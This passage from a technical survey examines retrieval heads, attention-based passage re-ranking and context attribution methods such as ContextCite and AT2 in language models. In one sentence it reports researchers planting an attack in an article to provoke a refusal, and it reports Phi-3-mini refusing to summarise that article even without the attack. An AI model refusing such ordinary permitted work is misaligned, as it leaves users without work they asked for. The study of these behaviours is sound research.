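Wu and colleagues then masked retrieval heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct and tested it on different kinds of task. One was extractive question answering, in which the answer is in a supplied document. GPT-4 wrote the questions from recent news articles so that Mistral could not have learned the answers in training. Masking retrieval heads lowered the F1 score by 9.2% and 23.1%, presumably for a smaller and a larger number of heads, while masking random heads made no significant difference.

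The other tasks were exam questions (MMLU), school maths problems (GSM8K) and questions that require several facts (MuSiQue). Masking retrieval heads hurt Mistral's performance considerably when it wrote out its reasoning step by step, and the model often overlooked important details of the question. Masking had little effect when the model gave only the final answer. Wu and colleagues suggest that these direct answers come mainly from knowledge the model learned in training and stores outside the attention heads.

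These masking experiments are better evidence about the effect of the task than Vashishth and colleagues' comparison of recurrent models, where the model design changed along with the task. Here the experimenter masks the same heads in the same way in a single trained network for every task. In the second comparison even the questions are the same, and only the instruction to write out the reasoning changes. The difference in damage must therefore come from what the model has to do.

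Retrieval may not explain the whole effect, however. A model of this size probably solves few maths problems without writing out the steps, so masking can't lower its score much in that case. A written solution also has many tokens, and any of them can be wrong. The explanation that the model answers from memory fits the exam questions better than MuSiQue, whose questions normally come with several paragraphs to combine.

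Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, compare tasks that all have short answers. They used a different scoring method to select heads in six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In Qwen3-8B, masking the top 50 heads lowered the score on a lookup task from 0.401 to 0.000. With the selected heads masked, the models were still about as good at naming the country a city belongs to, answering questions about well-known facts, and adding or subtracting two numbers. However, the lookup task used texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and the other tasks only a short question, so input length could explain part of the difference.

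In these results, whether a task needs retrieval heads depends on whether the model has to fetch something from its input, not on whether the task is generation or classification. A model doesn't need these heads to generate the name of the country that Paris belongs to, or to choose one of four exam answers, which is close to single-label classification, if it knows the answer. It probably would need them to label a hospital summary on the basis of one line, but none of these experiments includes such a task.

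Retrieval heads also do more than look things up in documents. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, masked the top 25 retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Its F1 score for finding answers in passages fell from 41.8 to 37.0, but its accuracy on maths word problems fell much further, from 60.7% to 38.9%. Masking 25 random heads also lowered accuracy on the maths problems by 8.7 points, so random masking isn't always harmless. Ma and Okazaki, in *From Interpretability to Performance*, found that the same model's accuracy on competition maths dropped below 10% when they masked more than 60 retrieval heads. These results fit Wu and colleagues' account, because a written solution constantly refers back to the problem and to earlier steps. But they also mean that a large drop after masking is not enough to show that a task involves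 looking something up in a document.

### Heads that change from one token to the next

Wu and colleagues' averages give one fixed list of heads per model. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the same copying criterion separately at every token the model wrote. Its needle was a random identifier, a long string of letters and digits that no model could have seen in training.

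In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads copied at an average step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads copied at least once. The sets of copying heads at neighbouring steps had an overlap of only 0.28 (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one). The overlap with a fixed list of the top 20 retrieval heads was 0.35, and it ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 across five models. A heat map of one well-known retrieval head would therefore often show a head that isn't copying at that step.

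The heads that do the copying in Llama-3.1-8B change constantly, but they come from a fairly stable pool of about a tenth of the model's heads. Lin and colleagues conclude instead that fixed lists miss most of the heads involved, even when the lists are longer. As further evidence, they cite the overlap between the active heads and a list of the top 100, which falls to 0.124. But the two sets together contain at least 100 heads, so this overlap means that they share at least 12.4 heads on average, out of about 13 that are active. Heads from the same top 100 therefore did nearly all the copying at each step.

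To test whether the active heads matter, Lin and colleagues ran the model twice at each step. The first run identified the heads that were copying, and the second produced the token with those heads masked. Masking them hurt performance far more than masking the same number of heads chosen from the fixed list or at random. When they masked 20 active heads per step, accuracy fell from 100% to zero, even though other retrieval heads became active in their place.

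The comparison with the fixed list is somewhat unfair, because masking a head at a step where it isn't copying can't interfere with copying. The test is also strict, since a single wrong character makes the whole answer wrong. If an identifier takes 20 tokens and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it reproduces the full identifier only 12% of the time.

### Training that strengthens retrieval heads

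Ma and Okazaki also tried to use retrieval heads to make models better at lookup. They masked a model's retrieval heads and collected answers from the normal and masked versions to the same everyday requests. The masked version tended to omit details or get them wrong. When asked to introduce a company called Chengdu Push Bio-technology, for example, it shortened the name to "Chengdu" and got part of the address wrong. Ma and Okazaki then trained the normal model to prefer its own answers to those of the masked version.

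The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on HELMET, a collection of long-input tasks, here with inputs of 128,000 tokens. As a control, Ma and Okazaki repeated the procedure but masked the same number of other heads.

| Heads masked to create the worse answers | Average of all tasks | Writing with citations | Ranking passages | Artificial recall tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 46.40 | 3.09 | 13.73 | 95.13 |
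| Non-retrieval heads | 47.19 | 3.45 | 11.38 | 96.69 |
| Retrieval heads | 48.68 | 5.25 | 18.16 | 95.44 |

About a third of the average gain also appears in the control, so that part doesn't depend on retrieval heads. The gains in citation and ranking seem to depend on them. Surprisingly, the recall tasks, which are closest to the needle test, improved less than in the control, but the model already scored near the maximum on them.

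The training requests averaged only 64 tokens, so the model did not simply practise on long documents. Training raised the retrieval scores of the 40 masked heads, the intended targets, by an average of 0.051, and those of the other heads by 0.001.

The effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B, where the average rose from 44.73 to 45.62, compared with 45.48 in the control. Ma and Okazaki attribute this to retrieval being spread over more heads in that model, which lets the unmasked heads make up for the masked ones. Each result comes from a single training run, so the 0.14-point gap from the control is probably noise.

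These results support the claim that retrieval heads help find information. The results are only indirect evidence about whether attention weights explain outputs, because the method does not test whether the weights for a particular answer point to the text that produced it.

### Decoding that raises attention to relevant text

In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the attention weights while a model was writing. They first studied why models fail at the simple task of following a path through a long list of links, where each point has exactly one link to the next. Qwen3-8B completed 57% of these paths when the list was 4,000 tokens long, but 19% at 16,000 and 1% at 32,000.

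One study looked at query-focused retrieval heads, a variant that researchers select by how much attention goes from the question to the relevant document. As the list grew, these heads still ranked the correct next link among the top 5% at most steps, even when the model usually chose the wrong one. But the total weight on the correct link fell roughly in line with accuracy.

Such a head can therefore attend to the right evidence while the model fails to use it. The top 5% is a loose standard. If each link takes 20 tokens, a list of 32,000 tokens has 1,600 links, 80 of which are in the top 5%. But the result is still a reason not to rely only on which words are darkest on a heat map, since a weight can be higher than most others and still be too small to determine the output.

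Their method, DySCO, tries to correct this in three stages for every new token:

- It averages the attention weights of 16 query-focused retrieval heads, and combines the result with those from earlier steps, to get a relevance score for each token in the context.
- It selects the smallest set of tokens that together hold about 95% of the total relevance, up to a limit of 8,192 tokens.
- It adds $\log \beta$ to the attention scores of these tokens in every head of the model, with $\beta > 1$, and then computes the next token.

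Adding $\log \beta$ to a selected token's attention score before the softmax multiplies its weight by $\beta$ relative to the unselected tokens. If $\beta = 3$ and only one token is selected, a weight of 0.1 rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9) = 0.25. Dangal and Shakya used the same operation to raise attention to commas and prepositions, mostly without benefit. DySCO differs mainly in which tokens it selects.

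With inputs of 128,000 tokens, DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's score by 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a set of difficult questions about long documents. It also added 3.5 points both on MRCR, which requires finding one conversation among many similar ones, and on checking claims about whole books. The next table compares DySCO with two altered versions for Qwen3-8B.

| Method | LongBench v2 (64,000 tokens) | Following a path (16,000 tokens) | Multiple-choice questions (128,000 tokens) |
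|---|---|---|---|
| Normal decoding | 43.4 | 19 | 61 |
| DySCO | 51.2 | 33 | 66 |
| DySCO with random heads | 47.0 | 20 | 63 |
| DySCO with tokens selected only once | 47.5 | 23 | 64 |

Randomly chosen heads produce almost half the gain on LongBench v2, perhaps because many ordinary heads also give some extra weight to relevant text. They produce almost no gain on the path task, which requires a different link at each step. That requirement probably also explains why selecting the tokens only once works poorly there.

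DySCO adds little computation when the input is much longer than the answer, but it makes generating the answer about 1.7 times slower. It also doesn't solve the underlying problem. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B followed the path correctly in 2% of cases with DySCO and 1% without it.

DySCO adds to the masking results by showing that putting more attention weight on the tokens that retrieval heads select improves the output. The distribution of the weights therefore matters, as well as the presence of the heads. But DySCO raises the weights of up to several thousand tokens at once in every head, so its success can't show which of those tokens determined a given word.

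### Retrieval without copying

Wu and colleagues' score detects only literal copying, so it may miss heads that retrieve by meaning, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out. Suppose a document mentions that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and a user asks which character lives in Paris. A head might attend to "Tower" and make "Yuki" more likely, because earlier layers have mixed the name into the vector at that position. The score doesn't count this as retrieval, since "Tower" and "Yuki" are different words.

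Gema and colleagues designed a score for such cases. For a head that gives position $j$ the weight $\alpha_j$, they compute

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j \, u_y \cdot (W_O v_j),$$

where $v_j$ is the value vector, $W_O$ is the head's output matrix, and $u_y$ is the vector that the model uses to score the correct answer token $y$. The result estimates how much the head directly raises the score of the answer by attending to that position. They add up the results for the needle and subtract the amount that text of the same length elsewhere would contribute on average.

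They tested the scores on NoLiMa, a version of the needle test in which the question and the needle share few or no words. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results after they masked the top 50 heads by each score. Without masking, its result was 0.401.

| How the heads were selected | Result with 50 heads masked |
|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' retrieval score | 0.292 |
| Attention weight on the needle, compared with other text | 0.148 |
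| Contribution to the answer, compared with other text | 0.000 |

The score in the middle row also uses only attention weights but doesn't require the words to match, and it finds heads that matter much more than those the retrieval score finds. Much of the retrieval score's weakness therefore comes from requiring literal copying. Adding the value vectors helped further in this model, but not in every model. In Gemma-3-27B, the score based on attention alone found the more important heads: after masking 20 heads, the result was 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the score that adds value vectors.

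Translation is another case where a model retrieves something without copying it. Patel and colleagues put the needle in one language and had the model answer in another, then looked for heads that attended to a source word while the model was writing that word's translation. People look for a similar pattern in heat maps of cross-attention, but these models have only self-attention. In Qwen2.5-7B, only 2 of the top 15 heads for answers in German were also among the top 15 ordinary retrieval heads for German.

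Masking 25 of these translating heads in Llama-3.1-8B cut its accuracy on maths problems from 60.7% to 6.7%, even though the problems and answers were in the same language. Much of this damage may have little to do with retrieval. Patel and colleagues analysed Qwen2.5-7B's errors on German exam questions and found that 64% of those caused by masking the translating heads involved incoherent text, compared with 13% of those caused by masking ordinary retrieval heads.

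The list of important heads therefore depends on the criterion. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in Llama-3.2-3B. Only 5 of the top 20 "contextual heads", which influence how much attention the model gives to relevant text, were also among the top 20 retrieval heads. Someone explaining an answer with attention has to choose a list first, and the heads on another reasonable list could highlight different words.

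### From heads to individual weights

Wu and colleagues chose retrieval heads because their highest weights match the output. A heat map of such a head is therefore expected to highlight the word the model has just written, and this isn't evidence of faithfulness. The independent evidence comes from masking the heads on new needles. Anyone explaining a particular answer should also choose the heads before seeing it, because among a thousand heads one could probably find one that points to almost any word. Lin and colleagues identify the active heads from the token they copy, which is useful for studying how models work but can't independently confirm where that token came from.

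A related objection to Gema and colleagues' score is that it selects heads that push the model towards the right answer, so removing those heads might harm the answer by construction. To test this, they masked heads that made similarly large contributions to the right answer, but mostly from text outside the needle. The results stayed close to normal, so it seems to matter that the contribution comes from the needle.

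Masking a head also removes all its attention weights at once. Suppose a head gives 0.6 to the answer, 0.3 to the opening marker and 0.1 to everything else. If the model fails without this head, losing the 0.6 weight is the most likely reason, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the other weights. This matters a great deal in a real document with several relevant passages, though hardly at all in the needle test, where the answer can only have come from the needle.

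Ma and Okazaki disabled heads by setting each one's whole output to zero. Gema and colleagues instead replaced each head's query with an average query from other texts, so the head still passed on information but could no longer direct its attention according to the question. Lookup still collapsed. This is stronger evidence than Ma and Okazaki's that the pattern of weights matters, though it comes from changing 50 heads at once.

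Lin and colleagues came closer to testing the positions with the highest weights. They had the model answer questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, but hid the documents except for short stretches around the positions that five selected heads attended to most. With heads from the fixed list of retrieval heads, Llama-3.1-8B reached an F1 score of 0.51, compared with 0.38 for random heads and 0.33 with no documents at all. Choosing the heads anew at each step raised the score to 0.56. In Llama-2-13B, however, retrieval heads and random heads both scored 0.38. Even where the method works, it shows only that the highlighted text is useful for answering the question. A model that had seen the full documents might have relied on something else.

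## Using attention to rank passages by relevance

Search systems often work in two stages. A fast program collects perhaps 100 candidate passages, and a slower model then sorts them by relevance to the query. A language model can do the sorting by writing out a ranked list, as in RankGPT. Its attention weights can also be used to rank the passages without it writing anything, because the words of a query tend to attend more to relevant passages. Rankings from attention are often about as good as the same model's written rankings, so the weights must carry information about relevance. They don't show whether the model would use a highly ranked passage in an answer.

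### In-context re-ranking

Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, call their method in-context re-ranking. They put an instruction, all the candidate passages and finally the query in one prompt. Because the query comes last, its tokens can attend to every passage. The score of passage $d$ for query $Q$ is

$$s(d, Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{l,h} \sum_{k \in Q} \sum_{j \in d} \alpha_{kj}^{l,h},$$

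where $\alpha_{kj}^{l,h}$ is the attention weight that query token $k$ gives to passage token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. The method adds up this attention over all heads and layers, averages it over the query tokens, and sorts the passages by the result.

Some passages receive more attention than others regardless of the query. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B both gave more attention to passages at the beginning and end of the prompt, and to titles, names and punctuation. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues run the model again with "N/A" in place of the query and subtract the new scores from the original ones. They do this for each token, and drop tokens whose result is unusually far below the passage's average.

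Suppose the first passage scores 5.0 with the real query and 4.5 with "N/A", while a passage in the middle scores 3.0 and 1.0. The first passage has the higher raw score, but after subtracting the "N/A" scores, the middle passage ranks higher, at 2.0 to 0.5. This corrected score measures how much the query changes the attention to a passage, which a heat map of the raw weights doesn't show.

The usual measure of ranking quality, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and gives more credit to relevant passages nearer the top of the first ten. If only one passage is relevant, a ranking scores 100 for placing it first, 63 for placing it second and 0 for placing it below tenth. Chen and colleagues used eleven datasets, nine of them from BEIR, a collection of search tasks in areas such as medicine, finance and fact-checking. With Llama-3.1-8B, in-context re-ranking averaged 49.1, compared with 48.6 for RankGPT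 and 40.1 for the word-matching program that supplied the candidates.

Chen and colleagues emphasise a larger average lead over RankGPT of 8.4 points. That average gives more weight to datasets with more queries, and is probably due in large part to the fact-checking set FEVER, where the lead was 17.8 points. With Mistral, in-context re-ranking led by 6.5 points even when every dataset counted equally, but Mistral produced its RankGPT rankings in the correct format only 34% of the time.

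The FEVER results suggest that attention captures more than shared words. One query is the false claim that Krzysztof Kieślowski directed *Night of the Living Dead*. Word matching and RankGPT both ranked a passage about one of Kieślowski's films first. In-context re-ranking instead chose the passage that names the real director, George A. Romero, which RankGPT ranked 28th.

Results depend heavily on how the weights are read. On two of the datasets, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 57.1 with the full method, 50.0 without the "N/A" correction, and 46.3 when only the last token of the query counted.

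### Limits of the correction

The correction removes only part of the bias. Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues (2026), in *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking*, shuffled the candidate passages and compared the scores before and after. The rank correlation would be 1 if passage order made no difference. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of scientific claims, it was 0.25 without the correction and 0.43 with it.

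Long passages also have an advantage because they have more tokens that can receive attention. Chen and colleagues argue that length gives no advantage because each query token's weights sum to 1, but that sum covers the whole prompt, not each passage. In *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, Tran, Li and colleagues (2025) tested over 4,000 cases in which the relevant passage was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one. Llama-3.1-8B gave the relevant passage the higher score in 31% of cases without the correction and 59% with it.

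The correction can also remove useful information. Some queries come with an instruction that describes the user and what they need. Karypis and colleagues found that the instruction affects the ranking only if it is next to the query. But then the "N/A" run also contains the instruction, whose tokens already direct attention to suitable passages, so subtracting this run removes part of the signal. On InstructIR, a dataset with long descriptions of users, the standard correction lowered Gemma-3-4B's score from 57.8 to 27.5. Leaving the instruction out of the "N/A" run raised it to 82.5.

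### Choosing heads from a small labelled set

An average over all heads includes many that do little to find relevant text. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed query-focused retrieval heads in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore score each head separately. For a query $q$ with a set $D^*$ of relevant passages, the score of head $h$ is

$$\text{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{d \in D^*} \sum_{k \in q} \sum_{j \in d} \alpha_{kj}^{h}.$$

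Zhang and colleagues score each head by the average share of attention weight that the query tokens give to the relevant passages. They average this score over a small set of examples and keep the top 16 heads, or 32 in a 70-billion-parameter model. They then rank new passages using only these heads' attention, with the "N/A" correction.

The examples need labels for the relevant passages but not for the answers. For BEIR, 128 real search queries from Natural Questions were enough. Three separate samples of that size produced lists of the top 64 heads with at least 50 heads in common. For long inputs, Zhang and colleagues used 70 questions from LongMemEval, which tests whether a chat assistant can use information from earlier conversations.

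Wu and colleagues' copying score uses attention from the answer as the model generates it. QRscore uses attention from the query to the whole relevant passage. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods shared only 8 of their top 32 heads. Masking the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, whereas masking the 32 copying heads did much less harm, even though they were selected using that test.

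The next table compares the heads as rankers in Llama-3.1-8B. Recall is the percentage of relevant passages that the method finds.

| Heads used for ranking | BEIR in random order, nDCG@10 | LongMemEval, recall |
|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 37.5 | 59.8 |
| All heads | 42.8 | 73.2 |
| 16 copying heads | 43.4 | 81.5 |
| 16 query-focused heads, chosen on the needle test | 46.8 | 83.4 |
| 16 query-focused heads, chosen on Natural Questions | 47.5 | 83.9 |
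| 16 query-focused heads, chosen on LongMemEval | 47.1 | 85.6 |

On BEIR, most of the gain of query-focused heads over copying heads comes from the scoring rule, since query-focused heads do nearly as well when chosen on the needle test used for copying heads as when chosen on realistic questions. Even random heads are fairly useful on LongMemEval, so some information about relevance seems to be spread widely through the model.

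Zhang and colleagues also used the heads to shorten inputs of 90,000 to 120,000 tokens. They ranked the parts of the text, kept the best few, and ran the model again on those alone. With the top ten parts, Llama-3.1-8B answered 60.2% of LongMemEval questions correctly. With the top three chapters, it correctly judged 46.5% of the claims about books in CLIPPER. *ReAttn* (Tian, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model scored 46.5% on LongMemEval and 31.3% on CLIPPER with the full text.

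Most of these gains came from giving the model a short, relevant selection of the text rather than from selecting heads. Ranking by all heads already gave 58.1% on LongMemEval and 43.8% on CLIPPER.

### Where the signal lies

A head can attend strongly to the relevant passage and just as strongly to the wrong ones. QRscore doesn't penalise this, so Tran and colleagues score heads by contrast instead:

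$$S_h = \frac{\exp(s_h(d^+)/t)}{\exp(s_h(d^+)/t) + \sum_{d^-} \exp(s_h(d^-)/t)}.$$

Here $s_h$ is the attention that a passage receives from the query in head $h$, $d^+$ is the relevant passage, and each $d^-$ is a similar but irrelevant one. The constant $t$ controls how sensitive the score is to differences in attention. Suppose one head gives 0.30 to the relevant passage and 0.35 to an irrelevant one, while another gives 0.20 and 0.02. QRscore ranks the first head higher. With $t = 0.1$, the heads' contrastive scores are 0.38 and 0.86, so the contrastive method ranks the second head higher.

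Tran and colleagues used 1,000 examples with 49 irrelevant passages each, and kept eight heads per model, fewer than 1% of the total. The effect was largest on Quora, where the task is to find duplicates of a question among many similar ones. Qwen3-4B scored 71.3 with all heads, 61.0 with query-focused heads and 81.2 with contrastive heads. But the retrieval program's original order scored 86.7, so even the contrastive heads made the ranking worse.

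Most of the contrastive heads lie in the middle layers. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (*Where Relevance Emerges*, 2026) found the same pattern by ranking passages with one layer at a time. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, the ranking improved through the early layers, peaked near the middle and got worse towards the end. Using four layers around the peak raised Qwen3-4B's average score on nine BEIR datasets from 44.9 to 47.3, but Llama-3.1-8B gained almost nothing and the smallest Qwen model did slightly worse.

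In *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking*, Tian, Mo and colleagues (2026) chose attention heads separately for each query. For each training query, they searched a pool of 64 promising heads for a combination of up to eight that ranked the passages best. They then trained a small network to predict a good combination from the query.

The next table gives nDCG@10 for Llama-3.1-8B. BRIGHT is a harder benchmark because finding the right passage takes reasoning. Its questions cover subjects such as biology, programming and mathematics.

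| Selection | Test | All heads | Selected heads or layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-focused heads | BEIR, 11 datasets | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| Contrastive heads | BEIR, 15 datasets | 50.2 | 52.1 |
| Contrastive heads | BRIGHT | 21.4 | 25.5 |
| Four middle layers | BEIR, 9 datasets | 48.1 | 48.3 |
| Best single layer for each dataset | BRIGHT | 17.5 | 20.9 |
| Heads chosen for each query | BEIR, 11 datasets | 48.5 | 50.5 |
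| Heads chosen for each query | BRIGHT | 16.2 | 19.8 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because the studies used different candidates and datasets. The single-layer result is an upper limit, because the researchers chose each layer by its results on the test. Selection raises scores by at most two points on BEIR and by three to four on BRIGHT.

The studies differ on which heads work best. In Tian and colleagues' tests on BEIR with Llama-3.1-8B, contrastive heads scored 47.5, one point below the average over all heads. The disagreement remains on the nine datasets that both studies used, where contrastive heads were about 0.9 points ahead of all heads in Tran and colleagues' results but about 0.8 points behind in Tian and colleagues'. Tian and colleagues ranked 200 candidates at a time instead of 40, which may have contributed to the difference. Choosing heads for each query beat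 a fixed list of query-focused heads by only 0.5 points.

Attention also seems to work best when all the candidates are in one prompt. With 100 passages in the prompt, *Where Relevance Emerges* reports scores of 45.7 for attention over all layers and 42.8 for a written ranking, both from Llama-3.1-8B. When the model ranked 20 passages at a time, attention fell to 43.5 and the written ranking rose to 45.3.

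In *RE³RANK* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026), a model first writes out its reasoning about the question and the candidate passages. The method then uses two selected heads to measure the attention from the tokens of this reasoning instead of from the question. The reasoning can mention things that the question leaves out, such as a person who connects two passages.

Across nine benchmarks, this raised Qwen3-4B's average nDCG@10 from 76.1, with two heads that started from the question, to 77.5. When Yan and colleagues trained both versions to rank passages, the scores rose to 82.2 and 80.3, so training helped more than the reasoning did. Both versions use selected heads, so these results don't show how much either gains over averaging all heads. The trained versions are also weaker evidence about ordinary language models, because training changed their attention weights to improve ranking.

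### Shared words and concentrated attention

*ReAttn* describes two problems with these rankings. First, query tokens attend too much to passage words that match them, so an irrelevant passage can rank highly because it repeats a name from the query. Second, a few tokens in a few passages receive most of the attention, leaving the other passages with scores too small to separate them well.

The correction for shared words borrows from older search methods. If a word from the query also occurs in a passage, *ReAttn* multiplies its attention score there by

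$$w = \frac{\log\frac{N+1}{n+1}}{\log(N+1)},$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates and $n$ is the number that contain the word. With 100 candidates, a query word that occurs in 90 of them keeps only 2% of its score, while one that occurs in four keeps 65%. Words that aren't in the query keep their full scores.

The second correction measures how evenly the attention is spread within each passage, on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies the passage's score by 1 plus the difference between this value and a weighted average over all candidates. If a passage has a value of 0.9 and the average is 0.8, its score rises by 10%. This could backfire when the relevant information is a single phone number or date, since attention should then be concentrated there.

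The gains were small. With query-focused heads, the two corrections together raised the BEIR average from 50.0 to 50.9 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 44.2 to 45.3 for Qwen2.5-7B. Each correction alone added 0.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B. With all heads, *ReAttn* gives an increase from 48.5 to 49.3 for Llama-3.1-8B, but its scores for the individual datasets average only 48.9. The corrections made almost no difference on LongMemEval.

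The correction for shared words seems to address a real weakness. Chen and colleagues had found that RankGPT did better than attention on DBPedia, a dataset where many irrelevant passages share words with the query. With a smaller Llama model, *ReAttn* also improved the all-heads ranking most on DBPedia, by 2.1 points.

### Relevance without an answer

The ranking scores in all these studies measure agreement with relevance labels, which is closer to testing plausibility than faithfulness. Relevance, like support, is a relation between two texts, so it doesn't depend on what any model does with them.

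In-context re-ranking also stops before the model writes an answer, so there is no answer for the passages to influence. If the model did answer, it could still rely on what it learned in training instead of the top-ranked passage.

When Tran and colleagues removed the last half of the layers from Mistral and Llama, the contrastive heads ranked passages almost as well as before, although the shortened models would probably not write sensible text. Information about relevance is therefore available well before the model has computed its next word, and the later layers may or may not use it.

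A model can find the right evidence and still use it badly, as Ye and colleagues found when models followed paths through long lists of links. On CLIPPER, the query-focused heads of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model ranked 94.6% of the relevant chapters in the top five, compared with 98.2% for a 70-billion-parameter one. When each model then judged the claims from its own top five chapters, the small model was right 24.4% of the time and the large one 74.1%. The chapters may still have influenced the small model's wrong answers, but its attention scores couldn't be used to tell whether it had understood them.

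RE³RANK writes out reasoning before it ranks the passages. After training, one network writes the reasoning and another supplies the attention weights. Those weights show which passages the second network connects with the reasoning, but the first network may have relied on different passages when writing it.

The needle test provides some evidence that query-focused heads affect answers as well as rankings. But with 100 candidates in the prompt, masking whole heads can't show which passage, if any, produced a particular statement.

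## Using attention to trace an answer to its source passages

Context attribution scores each part of a supplied text by its influence on a statement a model has written. Attention weights averaged over all heads do this well in some language models and badly in others. If researchers first learn how much each head should count, attention predicts the effects of removing text about as well as methods that run the model dozens of times per statement. Attribution methods use attention from the answer, whereas the ranking methods in the previous section use attention from the query before the model has written anything. Researchers can test attribution methods directly by removing passages.

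### Two measures of a good attribution

In the ContextCite paper, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested attributions with two measures, both based on removing passages and recomputing the probability of the model's original answer. To study one sentence of a longer answer, they kept the earlier sentences fixed and computed the probability of that sentence alone.

The top-*k* drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability when the experimenter removes the *k* highest-scored passages together. It extends the first section's log-probability measure to several passages.

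If removing one method's top three passages cuts the answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.02, its natural log probability drops by 3.7. If removing another method's top three cuts the probability only to 0.4, the drop is 0.7, so the second method found less influential passages. Removing several passages together also helps when two of them contain the same fact, because the model could still use one copy if only the other were removed.

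The linear datamodeling score covers the rest of the passages too. The experimenter removes random sets of passages and adds up the scores of those that remain. This sum serves as a prediction of how probable the answer still is. The measure is the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual probabilities. Suppose a method gives passages A, B and C the scores 3, 1 and 0:

| Passages kept | Predicted (sum of scores) | Actual probability of the answer |
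|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 0.80 |
| A and C | 3 | 0.60 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.65 |
| C | 0 | 0.05 |

The two middle rows are in the wrong order, which gives a correlation of 0.8. Neither measure needs people to mark the right passages, so both concern faithfulness rather than plausibility. They still assume that removing sentences is a fair test, which is doubtful when half the sentences are missing.

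### ContextCite and averaged attention

The simplest way to measure influence is to remove one sentence at a time and run the model again. This is slow for long texts. The Wikipedia articles in one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' datasets had 103 sentences on average, so each statement would take over 100 runs. ContextCite can manage with fewer:

- It makes 32 or more shortened versions of the text, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
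- It runs the model on each version and records the probability $p$ of the original statement.
- It fits a linear model that predicts $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$ from which sentences were present. Each sentence's coefficient is its score.

Normally, 32 observations can't determine 100 coefficients. ContextCite therefore uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, the model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a 98-sentence text, and two of those sentences seemed mainly responsible for the answer.

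Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with average attention on two question-answering datasets and one news summarisation dataset. Average attention came close to ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini. The tasks and the averaging method were the same, so the difference must come from the models. All three datasets involve text generation, so that alone doesn't determine whether average attention is reliable.

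ContextCite also found a passage that influenced an answer without supporting it. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and ContextCite traced the refusal to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The researchers had planted an attack in the article to provoke a refusal, but the model refused even without it.

### AT2: one coefficient per head

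ContextCite has to start again for every statement. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, proposed learning once how well each attention head predicts the effects of removal, and then reusing the result. They call the method AT2, for Attribution with Attention. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, it computes the attention that the answer $Y$ gives to a passage $s$, averaged over the answer's tokens:

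$$a_{\ell h}(s) = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{j \in Y} \sum_{i \in s} \alpha_{ji}^{\ell h}$$

The passage's score is a weighted sum of these numbers:

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h} \, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

AT2 learns one coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head and uses the same coefficients for every text. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them, one per head. If all the coefficients are equal, the score ranks passages exactly as average attention does.

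Suppose a model has only two heads and took its answer from passage A:

| | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from head 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Attention from head 2 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Average of the two heads | 0.275 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 × head 1 + 0 × head 2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

The average picks B, because head 2 attends to it so strongly. With coefficients of 0.8 and 0, the score picks A.

AT2 learns such coefficients from the effects of removing text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 prompts with the model's own answers. For each prompt, they made 32 random ablations, removing each context token with probability 1/2, and recorded the probability $p$ that the model still gave to a sentence of the answer. They started with equal coefficients and adjusted them until the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlated as closely as possible with $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. In the two-head example,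 removing A would make the answer much less probable and removing B would barely change its probability, so training would raise the coefficient of head 1 and lower that of head 2.

Training AT2 takes 64,000 runs of the model. ContextCite needs at least 32 runs per statement, so training AT2 takes about as many runs as using ContextCite on 2,000 statements. Unlike selecting query-focused retrieval heads, training AT2 doesn't require labels for the relevant passages.

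The coefficients can be negative, so a passage can get a negative score, which is impossible with raw attention weights. But each coefficient applies to a whole head. If one head attends to both "good service" and "horrible garbage" in a restaurant review, its contributions to the two phrases' scores have the same sign.

### Results for AT2

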